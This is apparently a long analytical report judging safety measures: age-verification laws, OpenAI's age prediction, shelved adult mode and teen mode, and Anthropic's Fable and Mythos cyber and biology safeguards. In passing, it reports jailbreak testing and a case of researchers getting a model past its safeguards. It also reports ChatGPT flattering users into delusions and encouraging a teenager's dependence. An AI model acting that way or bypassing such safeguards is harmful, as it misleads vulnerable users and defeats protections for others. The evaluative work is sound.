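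*Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026) measured the reaction to state age-verification laws using Google search data. For each state with a law, the study combined data from states without one into a *synthetic control*, an estimate of how searches would have changed if the state had not passed the law. Three months later, searches for the main complying site were 51 percent lower than expected, and searches for its main non-complying competitor were 48.1 percent higher. Searches for VPNs, which can make a user appear to be elsewhere, were 23.6 percent higher. A study from the Phoenix Center, a think tank, found that VPN searches jumped 47 percent in the week a law took effect and stayed high for about 20 weeks.

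The 51 percent fall in searches for the complying site and the 48 percent rise for its competitor don't show that nearly everybody switched, because the percentages have different starting points. If the complying site had 1,000 searches and its competitor 400, the first would lose 510 and the second would gain 192. The VPN figure doesn't measure how many people used a VPN. Google locates searchers by their internet address, so if somebody in Louisiana uses a VPN to appear in California, Google counts them as a Californian.

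Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, avoided these problems by using browsing records from a panel of about 550,000 American internet users who had agreed to tracking. The records show time spent on each site, whether or not the person used a VPN. For every 100 hours that people had spent on the 25 most popular adult sites, the researchers estimate that:

- 50 hours were on sites that never restricted access, and stayed there
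- 30 hours continued on restricted sites, mostly through VPNs
- 10 hours moved from restricted sites to unrestricted ones
- 10 hours stopped

Pornhub identifies a visitor's state by internet address, so its own records would show use in the blocked states falling to almost nothing. But in the panel, time on Pornhub fell by 54 percent, and time on all adult sites by only 8 percent. The panel, however, misses private browsing, and 87 percent of its devices are desktop computers, although most people watch pornography on phones.

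Whether displacement made things worse depends on which sites people moved to. Lang and colleagues warn that the laws push users towards less regulated parts of the internet. Brown and colleagues found that almost all the hours that moved went to XVideos and XNXX, with no meaningful shift to obscure sites. The 10 hours that stopped are a clear gain if an hour on those two sites does the same harm as an hour on Pornhub, but if it does twice as much, the added harm from the 10 hours that moved cancels the gain.

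### What happened to the children

None of these studies observed children, the group the laws are meant to protect. Search data doesn't show users' ages, and the browsing panel contained only adults. The panel's indirect evidence about children conflicts. Adults aged 18 to 24 used VPNs more and cut back less than those aged 25 to 44, so teenagers may do the same. But desktop computers in homes with children showed a larger drop than those in other homes, so the laws may have stopped some children from watching on the family computer.

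From October 2025 to March 2026, after age checks became compulsory in Britain, Ofcom monitored the phones, tablets and computers of 701 children aged 8 to 14. Ofcom's *Children's Passive Online Measurement Pornography services* (2026) reports that 8 percent visited a pornography site in a month. Half of those children visited only sites with age checks. Almost two-thirds of all visits lasted less than 10 seconds, which suggests that many children reached an age check and left.

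This is encouraging evidence for age checks. If every child who visited only sites with checks was turned away, and would otherwise have seen pornography, the checks halved the number who saw it. But some of those children may have got past a check, and others may have opened a site by accident and closed it immediately. On the other hand, the study's figures can't include children who had already stopped trying. Ofcom did not compare the results with an earlier round of tracking to see whether exposure had fallen, because it had changed its methods since then.

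The other half of the children, about 4 percent of the whole sample, reached sites with no age check and probably saw pornography there. Some had searched for such sites. In the earlier round, one 14-year-old boy had visited only Pornhub, for 26 minutes in a month. After the checks began, he visited 25 sites for an hour in total, including 25 minutes on a single site that didn't check his age. Pornhub could have counted him as a child it had kept out, even though he was watching more than before.

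He is one boy, and a year older, so his case doesn't show that the checks backfired, but it illustrates why evaluators have to follow the people a safeguard turns away. That is difficult even for a regulator with tracking software on children's phones. On iPhones, turning on a personal VPN disabled Ofcom's tracker, so researchers could lose track of children just as they were getting around the checks. A better study would recruit families before a new rule takes effect, record activity on the device, and keep following the same children afterwards, whichever sites they use.

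## Judging a case: age prediction, adult content and ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI planned to use age prediction to add sexual conversation to ChatGPT, a chatbot that millions of teenagers use. Pornography sites, by contrast, check ages so that they can keep showing adults the same content as before. OpenAI has since launched age prediction and a teenage version of ChatGPT but not the sexual content, so the three should be judged separately.

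### From ban to promise to pause

OpenAI banned erotic uses of its models in 2021. Steven Adler, who led its product safety team that spring, explained why in a New York Times essay that also ran as DT Next's *Moral hazard*. A customer's text game that used OpenAI's models often turned into sexual fantasy, some of it involving children. In one analysis, more than 30 percent of players' conversations were "explicitly lewd". Adler writes that the team worried about how attached people became to chatbots and had no tools for managing erotic use safely, but that erotica itself wasn't the problem.

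OpenAI began relaxing its rules in February 2025, when it allowed written erotica in some contexts, as Nolan reported. In September it introduced parental controls, and Altman set out the plan to separate teenagers from adults. In a post on October 14, Altman announced that OpenAI had "mitigated" the mental health problems behind its caution and would offer erotica to verified adults in December. He wrote that the old restrictions had made ChatGPT "less useful/enjoyable" for many people without such problems. 404 Media's *ChatGPT’s Hail Mary* quotes the post.

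The announcement surprised OpenAI's staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which draws on reporting by the Wall Street Journal. Hours earlier, the company had introduced a council of outside experts to advise it on users' wellbeing. OpenAI had already decided to go ahead with adult mode when it briefed the council in January 2026. The members objected unanimously. They expected erotic chats to encourage unhealthy dependence and minors to gain access, and one warned that OpenAI might create a "sexy suicide coach".

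OpenAI announced the rollout of age prediction that same month. It postponed adult mode in early March and had shelved it indefinitely by March 25. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) summarizes the Financial Times's reporting on why. Engineers found that models trained on sexual material also produced scenes of incest and bestiality, which were hard to filter out. Some employees doubted that the project fit the company's mission, and some investors saw a "relatively small upside" for the risk to the company's reputation. OpenAI said it would first do long-term research on the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment.

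Adult mode was still on hold months later. OpenAI's safety document for the models it released that August, *GPT-5.6* (2026), describes a filter meant to keep graphic erotica from reaching any user. In September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that adult mode had no launch date.

OpenAI never published how accurate its age detector had to be before adult mode could launch, and the detector was one of several problems. So we can't tell whether the company would have launched with the same detector if investors had been more enthusiastic.

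### How ChatGPT guesses a user's age

The software looks at how long an account has existed, when its owner is active, how they use ChatGPT and the age they gave. OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics they talk about. These are all weak clues, since someone who asks about algebra at four in the afternoon could be a pupil, a parent or a teacher.

If the software estimates that a user is under 18, ChatGPT switches the account to teen mode. An adult can switch back by taking a live selfie or, in some countries, uploading an identity document. A separate company, Persona, checks the selfie or document, deletes it within seven days and sends OpenAI only the age information. Predictions can change, so an account may be switched to teen mode after months as an adult account. Once somebody proves their age, OpenAI stops predicting it.

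OpenAI says it applies the teenage settings when it is unsure of a user's age, but it still has to decide how unsure it must be. A stricter threshold catches more teenagers but also more adults, who may then find that ChatGPT won't help with a short story about a suicide. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that some adults were put in teen mode after the launch and resented having to give up privacy to get out. A 14-year-old whom the software takes for an adult has no reason to complain. OpenAI will therefore hear mostly about adults mistaken for teenagers, and may be tempted to loosen the threshold.

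Advertising gives OpenAI a second reason to classify users of uncertain age as adults, because it can earn more from them that way. Adults on the free plan or the cheap "Go" plan may see advertisements, while teenagers currently see none on any plan, according to OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections*. There is no evidence that OpenAI has adjusted its software for this reason, but an auditor should check.

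The split between adults and teenagers also affects search and health features. In OpenAI's Atlas browser, a filter hides explicit links from teenagers by default, while some adults can turn it off. Teenagers have access to the health feature, which lets eligible American users connect their medical records to ChatGPT. The feature is on by default, but a parent with a linked account can turn it off. Parents may not have that option if the software mistakes their teenager for an adult.

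*ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), from Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, reports the most detailed outside test of age prediction. Testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds, then posed as young teenagers for seven days, sending about 1,000 prompts on subjects such as middle-school homework, puberty, locker combinations and needing a parent's permission. ChatGPT's replies referred to the user as 13, but none of the accounts moved to teen mode.

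Fried (2026) reported in *Not safe for kids* that OpenAI replied that it needs several signals and can take up to two weeks to predict a user's age. In the meantime, it gives users some extra protection, though less than teen mode. A seven-day test therefore can't rule out that the system would have switched a user to teen mode on the tenth day. But a child can have a lot of conversations in two weeks, and OpenAI would lose little by believing users who repeatedly say they are 13. Few adults would claim that, and any who did so as a joke could verify their age with a selfie.

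Without adult mode, age prediction is worth keeping. Previously, a teenager who gave a false age at sign-up got none of the teenage protections, so identifying even some of them is a gain. That gain could be large or tiny. The system mostly burdens adults, who are inconvenienced and lose some privacy, though most of them can correct a wrong guess. OpenAI should publish how many minors it misses, how many adults it wrongly restricts and how long a correction takes.

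### Twelve million teenagers

Mistaking teenagers for adults matters much more once ChatGPT has an adult mode. According to figures in The Decoder, OpenAI's software at times took about 12 percent of minors for adults, and about 100 million under-18s used ChatGPT each week. Together these figures imply that about 12 million minors a week could have reached erotic chats.

Suppose that without age prediction ChatGPT would have treated all 100 million as adults, and that it would have had no adult mode. The package of prediction and adult mode then protects 88 million of them. Let h1 be the average harm that the protections prevent for each of those teenagers, and h2 the average harm that adult mode adds for each of the 12 million it misses. Minors as a group gain only if

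88 × h1 > 12 × h2, which means h2 < 7.3 × h1.

If the protections prevent one serious case for every 10,000 teenagers, for example, they prevent 8,800 cases a year. Adult mode would cancel that benefit if it seriously harmed about one in 1,400 of the teenagers the software missed.

The Next Web reports a different error rate, about 10 percent. If that is also the share of minors whom the software took for adults, the limit rises from 7.3 to 9. But the article's figure is one in ten *users*, which could include adults taken for minors, so both error rates may be right. With a billion weekly users, of whom 100 million are minors, a 10 percent error rate means 100 million mistakes. If 12 million of those are missed teenagers, the other 88 million are adults in teen mode, as many as the teenagers correctly placed there. OpenAI would then be under great pressure to loosen the detector.

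The assumption that ChatGPT would otherwise treat every minor as an adult overstates the package's benefit, because teenagers who gave their real age at sign-up already had extra protections before age prediction arrived. If half of the 100 million had done so, and all 12 million missed teenagers came from the other half, age prediction would newly protect only 38 million, and the limit would fall to 3.2. If the 12 percent applied only to the half who gave a false age, the software would miss 6 million and newly protect 44 million, and the limit would stay at 7.3. It is unclear from the press reports which group OpenAI measured.

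h2 is an average over all the missed teenagers, many of whom would never have asked for erotica. If only one in ten used adult mode, the harm to each of those users would have to be 73 times what the protections prevent per teenager to cancel the benefit. But the missed teenagers may be unusually likely to want sexual content, because the software uses the topics people discuss as one of its clues to their age.

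If adult mode had required a selfie or an identity document from everyone, the concern would instead be how many teenagers can get past Persona, for example by using an older brother's face. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that code in the ChatGPT app referred to age verification for the mode. But the alarm over the 12 percent suggests that OpenAI planned to rely on prediction for at least some users.

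The calculation above compares launching both with launching neither, but OpenAI has since launched age prediction without adult mode, so the 88 million are already protected. Launching adult mode now would harm the teenagers it reached and protect no additional ones. OpenAI would therefore have to justify adult mode by its benefits to adults rather than by age prediction's benefits to teenagers.

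### What adult mode would do for adults, and to them

Altman's main argument is about freedom. When the announcement drew criticism, he wrote, "We are not the elected moral police of the world". Many adults read erotic novels without coming to harm, and a chatbot that refuses to write a love scene for a 40-year-old treats that person like a child. Allowing adult content would give those adults something they want.

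The privacy argument is harder for OpenAI to make. Altman wants conversations with AI to have legal protection like that for conversations with a doctor or lawyer, and he accepts that asking adults for ID compromises their privacy. Age prediction means most adults don't have to show ID, but it requires analysing how everybody uses ChatGPT. An adult mode that required verification from every user would be safer for teenagers, but Persona would, at least briefly, hold information identifying people who want erotica.

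Most of the public argument was about children, but nearly all of adult mode's users would be adults, whom even a perfect age detector would not protect. If 5 percent of 900 million adults used the mode and it seriously harmed one in 1,000 of them, it would harm 45,000 adults. If 5 percent of the 12 million teenagers the age detector missed also used it, and were ten times as vulnerable, it would harm 6,000 teenagers. These rates are invented, but as long as both groups used the mode at the same rate, it would harm more adults than teenagers unless teenagers were about 75 times as vulnerable.

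Some of OpenAI's employees had raised this problem, warning of compulsive use, of users drifting towards more extreme material, and of the chatbot displacing real relationships. Adler describes a 35-year-old man who killed himself after OpenAI shut down a ChatGPT persona he called his "beloved". The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* covers a New York Times investigation that found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died.

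Those cases come from ordinary ChatGPT, and they don't show how often such crises happen. Among hundreds of millions of users, some would have had a crisis anyway. But the cases are a good reason to find out whether erotic chats increase attachment before offering them to everyone.

Adler thinks OpenAI should have to prove the product is safe. Altman's October announcement gave little evidence that the company had solved the product's mental health problems. Later that month, OpenAI published figures on how common signs of suicidal thoughts and psychosis were among its users, but no earlier figures to compare them with, so readers couldn't tell whether these signs had become more or less common. Adler wants regular reports, perhaps quarterly, like those YouTube, Meta and Reddit publish on other kinds of safety.

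OpenAI's record supports the demand. In spring 2025 it released a version of ChatGPT that reinforced users' delusions, then withdrew it and admitted that it hadn't tested for excessive flattery. Adler says such a test can cost less than $10 in computing power.

OpenAI does have some of the comparisons Adler wants. In simulated conversations about self-harm, 96.7 percent of messages were acceptable from the model ChatGPT used in June 2026, compared with 90.1 percent from the more capable of its two August replacements. The decline is statistically significant, on a deliberately difficult test. But OpenAI reports that undesirable responses did not increase when it tried the new model in live experiments. The live result matters more, and OpenAI published no numbers for it.

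Shelving adult mode was the right decision on this evidence. OpenAI's age detector reportedly had a high error rate, its model sometimes wrote illegal scenes, its own advisers unanimously opposed the feature, and the company had no published data on dependence. A later version might be defensible if every user had to verify their age and a trial with adult volunteers found no increase in dependence. The trial should last months, because attachment takes time to develop and a two-week trial would mostly measure the effect of novelty.

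### Does teen mode protect teenagers?

ChatGPT for Teens launched on August 18, 2026, as a collection of settings within ordinary ChatGPT. OpenAI argues that it can help pupils who have nobody at home to explain their homework, and reports promising early results from its own study tools, though the launch statement includes no figures. According to *Meet OpenAI’s ChatGPT for Teens* (Ortutay, 2026), Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wanted the product to be safe even for families who ignore the parental controls.

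That is a sensible aim, because many families will ignore parental controls. Torney and Radesky point out in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that such controls on social media don't help most families, since people don't understand them or don't turn them on. They wanted to know how many parents and teenagers had linked their accounts, how quickly alerts arrived and how often the system failed to send one. A teenager has to agree to the link and can undo it at any time.

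Their colleagues at the Youth AI Safety Institute then tested ChatGPT with more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after. Some protections worked well. ChatGPT refused every direct request for romantic or sexual role-play in both rounds and generally did not help with suicide, self-harm or eating disorders.

It was less good at directing teenagers to sources of help. Child psychiatrists had identified 201 prompts that should be answered with a crisis resource, and the testers sent them from accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

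| ChatGPT's reply | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave any hotline, professional or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged talking to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The institute stresses in its summary that the new version missed more than one in four referrals. The old version missed 23 percent, so the difference is about six prompts out of 201 and could easily be chance. The fall in replies that named a hotline is harder to attribute to chance. For depression, the share fell from 63 percent to 3 percent, though for drugs and alcohol it rose from 4 to 58 percent.

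Teen mode may not have caused any of these changes. OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's main models on August 6, in the middle of the institute's first round of tests, so the "before" results may mix two models. The institute acknowledges that it can't separate the new model's effect from that of the teenage settings. It also didn't measure how often its reviewers agreed with each other. OpenAI says its own larger data set shows that under-18s saw *more* hotline information over the period. Without knowing how many conversations warranted a hotline, we can't tell whether that contradicts the test.

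The parental alerts did worse. Testers linked more than a dozen new accounts to a parent's and talked explicitly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour, but no parent received an alert. OpenAI responded that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, and added this to its help page. The institute found that some of its accounts had been linked for longer. It did receive alerts on two accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. Before the launch, one alert arrived three hours late and the other three days late. After the launch, both arrived within an hour.

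So the alerts seem to have become faster, but not getting one still doesn't mean that a teenager is safe. In September 2025 Altman promised that if a teenager was having suicidal thoughts, OpenAI would try to contact the parents, and the authorities if harm was imminent. A parent who remembers that promise might watch less closely than one who had never heard of the alerts.

Parents can set Study Hours, during which ChatGPT is supposed to teach rather than give answers, but a teenager can easily avoid this by deleting "@study" from a message. OpenAI says it chose this flexibility after consulting teenagers and education experts. The choice is reasonable for a 17-year-old, and a strict lock might just send pupils to another chatbot.

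With Study mode off, the homework reminder appeared in 91 percent of tests and offered to help the pupil learn. ChatGPT then did the whole assignment anyway in all 80 cases, compared with about 80 percent before the launch. A pupil who ignores the reminder may now find it easier to cheat.

The institute rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" and wants OpenAI to keep teenagers off it until independent tests show that the protections work. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) discloses industry funding, including from makers of some products the institute evaluates. The individual findings are useful but don't justify the recommendation by themselves. The test compared one version of ChatGPT with another and didn't examine what teenagers would do if they were kept off ChatGPT. Some would claim to be adults, as the testers did, and lose the protections that work.

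### What OpenAI's own scores measure

In August 2026 OpenAI published its first safety scores for users under 18. It tested models on some of the most difficult examples from real use and counted how often their replies met the company's standards for teenagers. The table compares the main June model with the more capable of its August replacements.

| Subject | June model | August model |
|---|---|---|
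| Age-restricted goods and dangerous activities | 72.5% | 86.5% |
| Sexual content | 96.2% | 97.1% |
| Eating disorders | 63.5% | 80.8% |
| Emotional reliance | 93.7% | 92.1% |
| Self-harm | 97.7% | 98.7% |
| Gore | 83.2% | 87.2% |

Results on eating disorders improved from 63.5 to 80.8 percent, and the institute's reviewers also praised many of ChatGPT's answers on that subject. But OpenAI writes that it observed no statistically significant differences between the models. A rise that large would normally be significant in a test with more than about 50 examples per model. Either the test was very small or the statement doesn't apply to every row, and OpenAI doesn't give the number of examples.

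OpenAI warns that these scores don't estimate how often bad replies occur in normal use, because it chose hard cases. The scores also apply only when ChatGPT has already identified the user as a teenager, so they would be just as high if age prediction missed every child who lied about their age. And a reply can avoid forbidden content without giving much help. The August model scored 98.7 percent on self-harm, while the institute found that 12 percent of replies to its suicide and self-harm prompts offered no hotline, professional or medical resource.

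OpenAI says a later model, GPT-6 Astra, applies its limits for under-18s more consistently. That would improve the content protections, but better replies won't alert a parent or move a 13-year-old out of an adult account. OpenAI could report on parental alerts and age prediction too, starting with how many teenagers have a linked parent and what share of serious conversations lead to an alert.

### Closing the chat instead

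Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, took the opposite approach and stopped letting under-18s have open-ended chats in late 2025. It had faced intense criticism over the safety of minors, including after the death of a 14-year-old user who had suggested to a chatbot that they could "die together and be free together", as DT Next recounts.

A company that withdraws its main product from teenagers gives up customers, so the measure is easier to trust than one that attracts customers. Withdrawing can still help the company commercially, since it may calm regulators and protect the adult business. The measure also depends on telling teenagers from adults. If Character.AI mistakes a teenager for an adult, the teenager can keep chatting. A teenager it correctly turns away may switch to a less careful companion app or to ChatGPT.

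Withdrawing a product from teenagers makes more sense for a companion service than for a general assistant. A teenager may well be better off without an AI companion, but losing ChatGPT would also mean losing help with subjects such as chemistry. OpenAI could in principle remove the companionship and keep the academic help, and its rules for teenagers come close to this. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) committed the company to encouraging offline relationships, and the 2026 rules add that ChatGPT should not encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings.

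In the institute's tests, ChatGPT still often talked like a friend. When a tester mentioned that friends were worried about the tester talking to it so much, ChatGPT gave the same reassurance before and after the launch: "You don't have to stop talking to me." It reliably suggested talking to a trusted adult when the danger came from another person, but rarely when the worry was the teenager's attachment to ChatGPT.

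Teen mode's limits on sexual and dangerous content are good enough to keep, but OpenAI should stop advertising its alerts and study controls to parents as a safety net until they pass an outside test. It is still unknown whether the product as a whole reduces harm. The tests found no improvement in missed crisis referrals, so by that measure even a small rise in teenage use would add harm. Such a rise is plausible, since Ortutay notes that homework tools could help OpenAI bring its products into schools.

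OpenAI may already have the data to settle the question, because it introduced teen mode gradually. If OpenAI chose at random which teenagers got the new settings first, it could compare them with those still waiting on how often they had a crisis, how long they stayed in conversations late at night, and whether they reached a person who could help.

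## Judging a case: safeguards that allow the sale of models with dangerous capabilities

Unlike ChatGPT's age checks, which protect the user, some safeguards protect other people, such as patients at a hospital whose computers an attacker might shut down with an AI model's help. As AI models have become capable enough to cause that kind of damage, whether a company can sell them at all has come to depend on safeguards.

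On November 9, 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can use it. Claude Mythos 5.2 has fewer safeguards, and organisations that want it for security or biomedical work have to apply. Fable's safeguards are a clear example of an enabling safety measure, because *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says they are what "allows us to make it available to all users".

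A developer first tests what the unprotected model can do, for example whether it can break into a computer network or help somebody make a biological weapon. The developer then adds protections and tests how well they work. If it judges the remaining risk acceptable, it releases the model. Governments and outside firms help with the testing, but the developer usually makes the final decision.

Fable's main protection is a set of *classifiers*, separate AI systems that watch for risky requests and stop the model from answering them. An older Claude model answers instead (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). A false alarm therefore gives the user a somewhat worse answer rather than a refusal, so Anthropic can accept more false alarms.

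### From fifty organisations to everyone

In April 2026, through a scheme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the first model of this class, Claude Mythos Preview, to about 50 organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic at the time considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a public release. In early June it expanded the scheme to about 200 organisations (Tolomia, *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*, 2026). When it announced the expansion, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release.

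About a week later, Anthropic launched Fable 5 to the public and described the safeguards as "robust enough for a general release". The two statements can both be true, because Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on these safeguards in the month before the launch, and they may have finished just in time. But the launch announcement didn't include a score that the safeguards had to reach, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic improved the safeguards to meet its standard or lowered the standard.

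The published test results were good. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a *universal jailbreak*, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour, and found none. Britain's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic conceded that preventing all universal jailbreaks was probably impossible, and said it aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone used them widely.

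Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on both models, because Amazon researchers had got Fable to do some security work that its safeguards should have blocked. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended the models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company then trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Fable returned on July 1.

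Anthropic also gave the tasks in Amazon's report to its less capable models and to two competitors' models, and found that they could do the same work. Here the "competitors already sell it" argument has a proper test behind it, which suggests that the incident itself exposed nobody to much extra danger. The incident still cost Anthropic nearly three weeks of sales of its best public model. A company that can lose its main product over a weak safeguard has a strong reason to keep the safeguard working, at least in the ways the government checks.

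### What Fable should be compared with

The right baseline for judging Fable is Opus, the weaker model that Anthropic already sold. An unprotected Mythos on sale to everybody would be a more flattering baseline, but it was not the real alternative. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz made this point in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, telling users annoyed by the blocks that without Fable they would have had Opus, not Mythos. Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview off general sale for about two months, and this is better evidence than any statement that it would have held an unprotected Mythos back.

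Suppose 1,000 people a year try to use a Claude model for a serious cyberattack. With Opus, 20 succeed. With an unprotected Mythos, 100 would. Fable's safeguards hold against 950 of them, who get only the help that Opus would have given, and 19 of those succeed. Of the 50 who get past the safeguards, 5 succeed, for a total of 24. Anthropic could say that its safeguards prevent 76 attacks a year, because an unprotected Mythos would have led to 100. But Fable still leads to four more successful attacks a year than Opus, which Anthropic would otherwise have sold.

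The benefits need the same treatment. Anthropic often cites the software flaws that Glasswing's partners have found, but those partners had Mythos before Fable existed and would have kept it if Fable had never launched. Fable blocks most serious security work, so it adds little to defence, and its benefits are mainly in ordinary work. The payments company Stripe, for example, reported that Fable 5 took a day to make a change across 50 million lines of code that would have taken a team more than two months. Saving that much time for thousands of customers could well be worth a small increase in risk, though other people would suffer any resulting attacks.

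Total harm also depends on how much people use the model, and Anthropic cut the price by a fifth with version 5.2. It relaxed the safeguards too. Pogorelec reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 percent fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, with 60 percent fewer blocked in cybersecurity and 40 percent fewer in biology. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones.

A filter that blocks fewer requests can be more accurate or weaker. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 blocked requests were dangerous, and Anthropic stopped blocking 550 of the 1,000. If all 550 were harmless, no protection would be lost. If 5 were dangerous, the filter would let through half of the dangerous requests it used to stop, and the company could still announce 55 percent fewer blocks. As with ChatGPT's age detector, complaints will come mostly from people the filter wrongly stops. Anthropic should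 publish the share of dangerous requests that the old and new filters each miss on the same test.

Even "as robust" is a lower standard than it sounds, because the model behind the safeguards has improved. A Mozilla engineer quoted by Pogorelec said that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled version 5.1's results at finding flaws in the Firefox browser. In the example, if an unprotected new model would let 180 attackers succeed instead of 100, and the safeguards still held against 95 percent, Fable would add eight attacks a year instead of four. To keep the figure at four, the safeguards would have to hold against 97.5 percent. Anthropic recognised this problem with Fable 5.1, choosing a wider safety margin because the model had become better at hacking. There were still fewer false alarms than with Fable 5 at its launch.

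### Who gets the version with fewer safeguards

Defenders and attackers use the same skills, so to sell Mythos, Anthropic has to judge the customer as well as the request. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three levels of access that the company has offered security professionals since October 2026, all of which include Mythos. Anthropic says independent researchers, volunteers who maintain free software and bug bounty hunters can apply for the lowest level. In seven months, access to this class of model had widened from about 50 organisations to any individual who passes the checks.

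OpenAI aimed to reach large numbers of users sooner. In February 2026 it began Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives people fewer refusals in security work once they verify their identity through an automated process. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced in April that the scheme was growing to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Customers at the highest levels could get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to refuse less. OpenAI first released that model to a limited group of security companies and researchers, and also gave it to government institutes in the United States and Britain to test.

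OpenAI justifies broad access by saying it does not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". A list of 50 approved organisations leaves out nearly everyone who has to protect a computer network, including small hospitals and water companies that may be easier to break into than a bank. The objection to broad access is that an identity check confirms who customers are but reveals very little about what they intend. An honest customer can also lose a password or hire someone untrustworthy.

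Suppose each approved customer has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of somebody misusing its access. With 50 customers, the chance of at least one misuse in a year is about 5 percent. With 200 it is 18 percent, and with 3,000, 95 percent. The companies therefore have to plan to catch misuse after they grant access. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days to look for attacks, and OpenAI may restrict its more permissive models for customers who don't want their data stored. Both policies reduce privacy for honest customers.

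A company can also widen access by offering a narrower product. Anthropic's large business customers can use Mythos inside Claude Security, a tool that scans their code for flaws and suggests repairs, without going through the verification programme. Anthropic introduced this in August in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. A hospital would get most of what it needs from the tool, and someone who misused it would get much less than from an open conversation with Mythos. This seems a better way to reach thousands of defenders than approving thousands of people for the model itself.

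### Flaws found and flaws fixed

The main argument for giving defenders these models is that defenders can then find weaknesses before attackers do. Tolomia reports that Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. The Japanese trade report *Anthropic、Cyber Verification Programを拡張* (三村, 2026) says the count of verified flaws was over 129,000 by October.

Mythos is also better at this than the models below it, though the gap is smaller than its reputation suggests. Anthropic tested whether its models could rediscover 1,829 flaws that others had already published. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6 percent of them, and Opus 5.5 without its safeguards found 81.3 percent. The difference is about 150 flaws, or nearly half of those Opus missed. An attacker would gain the same advantage by getting hold of Mythos instead of Opus without its safeguards.

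Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that partners had patched almost none of the flaws, and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details. Anthropic explains that publishing an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. That is a good reason to withhold the details of each flaw, but it doesn't justify withholding the number of repairs that have reached users.

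The security firm VulnCheck has since gone through Anthropic's public list of AI-found flaws and counted 217 marked as fixed, with another 4,866 that the software's maintainers knew about (*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). That is a repair rate of about 4 percent. The true rate may be much higher, because companies can repair flaws they find in their own software without telling anyone. But Anthropic (2026) conceded in October that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk", and launched a programme to help defenders of power grids, water systems and free software.

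OpenAI says its tool Codex Security has contributed to fixing more than 3,000 serious flaws, which is a more useful number than a count of flaws found. But it doesn't say how many flaws the tool found that remain unfixed. The tool is also separate from GPT-5.4-Cyber, the more permissive model, so the figure isn't evidence for that model.

Fixing flaws is only a step towards the goal of fewer successful attacks. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports more than 100,000 recorded flaws by mid-November. Attackers had exploited about 1.4 percent of them, much the same share as before, so the number of exploited flaws has also roughly doubled. Some of these may be old weaknesses that attackers were already using and defenders have only now noticed, which would make the rise partly good news, but we can't tell from the counts.

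### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

In biology, the question is how much a model would help someone make a dangerous virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the best experiment so far. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone on harmless tasks that together resemble the steps of producing a virus. Of these participants, 77 were randomly assigned to use the leading AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 could use only the internet.

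| | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence of tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference is statistically significant, although the AI group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. People in the AI group also lost some faith in the models over the weeks, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped.

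This is reassuring, especially because the models in the trial ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured roughly the most help that such safeguards could have denied novices at that time. But so few people finished the core tasks that the trial couldn't rule out a substantial effect. Hong and colleagues had expected 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish. With the actual numbers, they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The 95 percent confidence interval includes a 2.6-fold increase in completion, which would raise the share of novices who finish from 6.6 percent to about 17 percent.

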